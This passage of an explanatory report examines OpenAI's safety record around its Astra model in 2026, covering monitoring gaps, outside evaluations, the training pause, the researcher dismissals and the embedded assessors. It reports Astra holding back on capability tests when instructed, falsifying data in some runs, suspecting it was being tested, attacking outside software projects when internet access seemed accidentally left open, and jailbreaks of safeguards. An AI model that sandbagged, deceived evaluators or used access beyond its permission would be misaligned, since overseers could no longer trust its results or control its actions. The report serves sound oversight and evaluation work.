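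OpenAI concluded that if a model did this covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". Astra was following instructions in these tests, and OpenAI did not report that Astra had ever held back on a real capability test. Still, the result weakens every rating that depends on a score. The 2025 Framework sets no binding threshold for hidden abilities. OpenAI wrote that, without new ways to show that its models are well behaved, it would not accept a further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit", which the card doesn't specify.

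These results strengthen the critics' case for making someone responsible for risks outside the three main categories, a duty the 2023 Framework had given to the Preparedness team. The results don't show whether that team still existed.

METR reported in October that the system OpenAI used in July to monitor its internal AI agents had gaps, which supports the critics' view of OpenAI's safety work before August. According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI said at the end of October that its new monitors had flagged the Hugging Face break-in more than 30 hours ahead in a replay. That result favors OpenAI, although a monitor built after an incident ought to recognize that incident.

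### What outsiders could check before Astra's launch

Several outside groups tested both GPT-5.6 and Astra, so their relationships with OpenAI continued after the reported disbanding. One was Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive or undermine their developers. It had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol in July, according to its *Scheming research*.

Apollo had only three days with a near-final version of Astra. The model falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one exercise, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra often wrote in its reasoning that it was probably being tested. Apollo did not consider the low rates of misbehavior substantial evidence either way, given this awareness and the short testing time.

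The UK AI Security Institute was also short of time and couldn't finish testing how well monitors can follow Astra during long tasks. It did find attacks of a kind that OpenAI's own tests had missed. OpenAI had planted tempting targets near very hard hacking problems, and Astra never attacked them. The institute instead simulated hacking tests in which someone seemed to have left the internet connected by accident. Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Because the tests were simulated, and Astra often suspected this, the institute was unsure how it would act in a real setting.

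The safeguards did better in testing. SecureBio found that Astra refused 82.9% of the biology requests it should have refused, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Four private companies found no jailbreaks serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria, but OpenAI's own searches found new ones, which it then worked to fix. The card's account of jailbreak testing includes no results from the UK institute, which had broken Sol's cybersecurity safeguards in every round.

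OpenAI published unflattering results in its own launch document, which is a reason to trust the process. But the short testing periods support the critics' complaint that outsiders couldn't examine the company's models properly.

### The pause on model work

OpenAI used the two-week training halt after the Hugging Face incident to improve isolation, monitoring and alignment training. It held back some larger reinforcement learning runs for longer and restarted the largest on 28 August. On 1 September it was still delaying some smaller experiments.

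In a letter of 29 October, House Democrats asked OpenAI to keep a pause in place until it had independent oversight. Constantin reported that the lawmakers described a halt to training, testing and tool use for the company's most capable models. That is broader than what remained of the August pause, most of which had ended two months earlier, so they were probably referring to a different one.

Stopping work on a leading model is expensive, so both pauses are evidence that OpenAI's leaders took the risks seriously. They don't show whether a Preparedness team had any part in the decisions to pause. The August pause also ended when OpenAI decided that its own new requirements were in place, and the lawmakers had objected to a company having the power to make that decision alone.

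### The October dismissals

Around the start of October, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. In an open letter they posted on 8 October, Korbak and colleagues called themselves "safety and alignment employees". Korbak had worked on keeping models' written reasoning readable and had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's program of safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Balesni, a founding member of Apollo Research, had worked on tests of models' alignment.

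OpenAI accused the three researchers of a "breach of trust". CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* quotes a company statement that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". Constantin wrote that OpenAI had reportedly checked their personal phones and seen that their Signal conversations with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, were set to delete messages automatically. The three say they never shared confidential information outside the company.

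Each gave a different explanation in the letter:

- **Korbak** said he had tried to follow the rules on working with outside investigators, but that OpenAI was still writing them during the Hugging Face investigation.
- **Balesni** said he had been coordinating with other companies on keeping models monitorable, with the knowledge of board members and senior executives, and had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.
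- **Wang** said she had been given access to an executive's email for recruiting, had asked OpenAI to remove it, and had opened a sensitive message by accident. She said she told the executive within minutes.

They also denied leaking a story to The Information about new model designs that would be harder to monitor.

The two sides mainly disagree about whether the policies were clear. Both could be describing the same events honestly if OpenAI had a clear general rule about sensitive information but no clear rule about what investigators needed to know. That wouldn't explain the dispute over Wang, which depends on whether she opened the email by accident. To judge between the two accounts, an outsider would need OpenAI's written rules from that summer and the findings of its investigation.

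The dismissals don't support either side in the August dispute. The letter does not discuss the Preparedness team, and the three researchers' work was closer to that of the alignment team, which Kolter had listed separately in May. Counting them as losses from Preparedness is therefore a guess. Their letter does support a broader criticism of OpenAI. They wrote that colleagues had become afraid to raise concerns or work with outside experts, and such fear would make it harder for outsiders to learn about problems of any kind. They also worried that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to end its work with METR or give outside auditors much less access.

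### Employee-like access

On 12 September, shortly after Anthropic made a similar pledge, Sam Altman promised to give independent evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access to OpenAI. OpenAI had already been supporting independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. The companies that took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* shared their most capable internal models and private information about how they used and monitored AI.

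Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) made a new proposal, to place outside evaluators inside the company while it was building a model. It argued that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, and a tester who sees only the model can't check those.

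On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. They can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Apollo's terms are among the more generous. According to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months within OpenAI investigating whether models try to undermine attempts to control them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit to review OpenAI's own alignment tests.

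Critics thought this fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time. It also told NPR that no standards exist yet for this kind of work.

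Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, took a position between the two. He welcomed the pilot, praised the choice of partners and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to do it. But he said it did not meet Altman's commitment, and he suspected OpenAI of retreating from the September pledge because the announcement didn't mention that pledge. His mixed assessment seems fair, since OpenAI kept working with METR and the worst fear in the October letter did not come true, but the researchers' concern about limited access was largely justified.

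The agreements are unlikely to settle the August dispute. OpenAI said they cover alignment, safeguards and monitoring, and the Apollo and Transluce projects are not about biology or the organization of safety staff. An assessor with a narrow assignment and no access to Slack may never have a reason to ask who manages the biology and cybersecurity leaders or whether they belong to one team, though an ordinary employee could probably find out in a few minutes.

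Apollo did secure the right to explain publicly what limits OpenAI had placed on its work. If its four months began with the announcement, they will end in March 2027.
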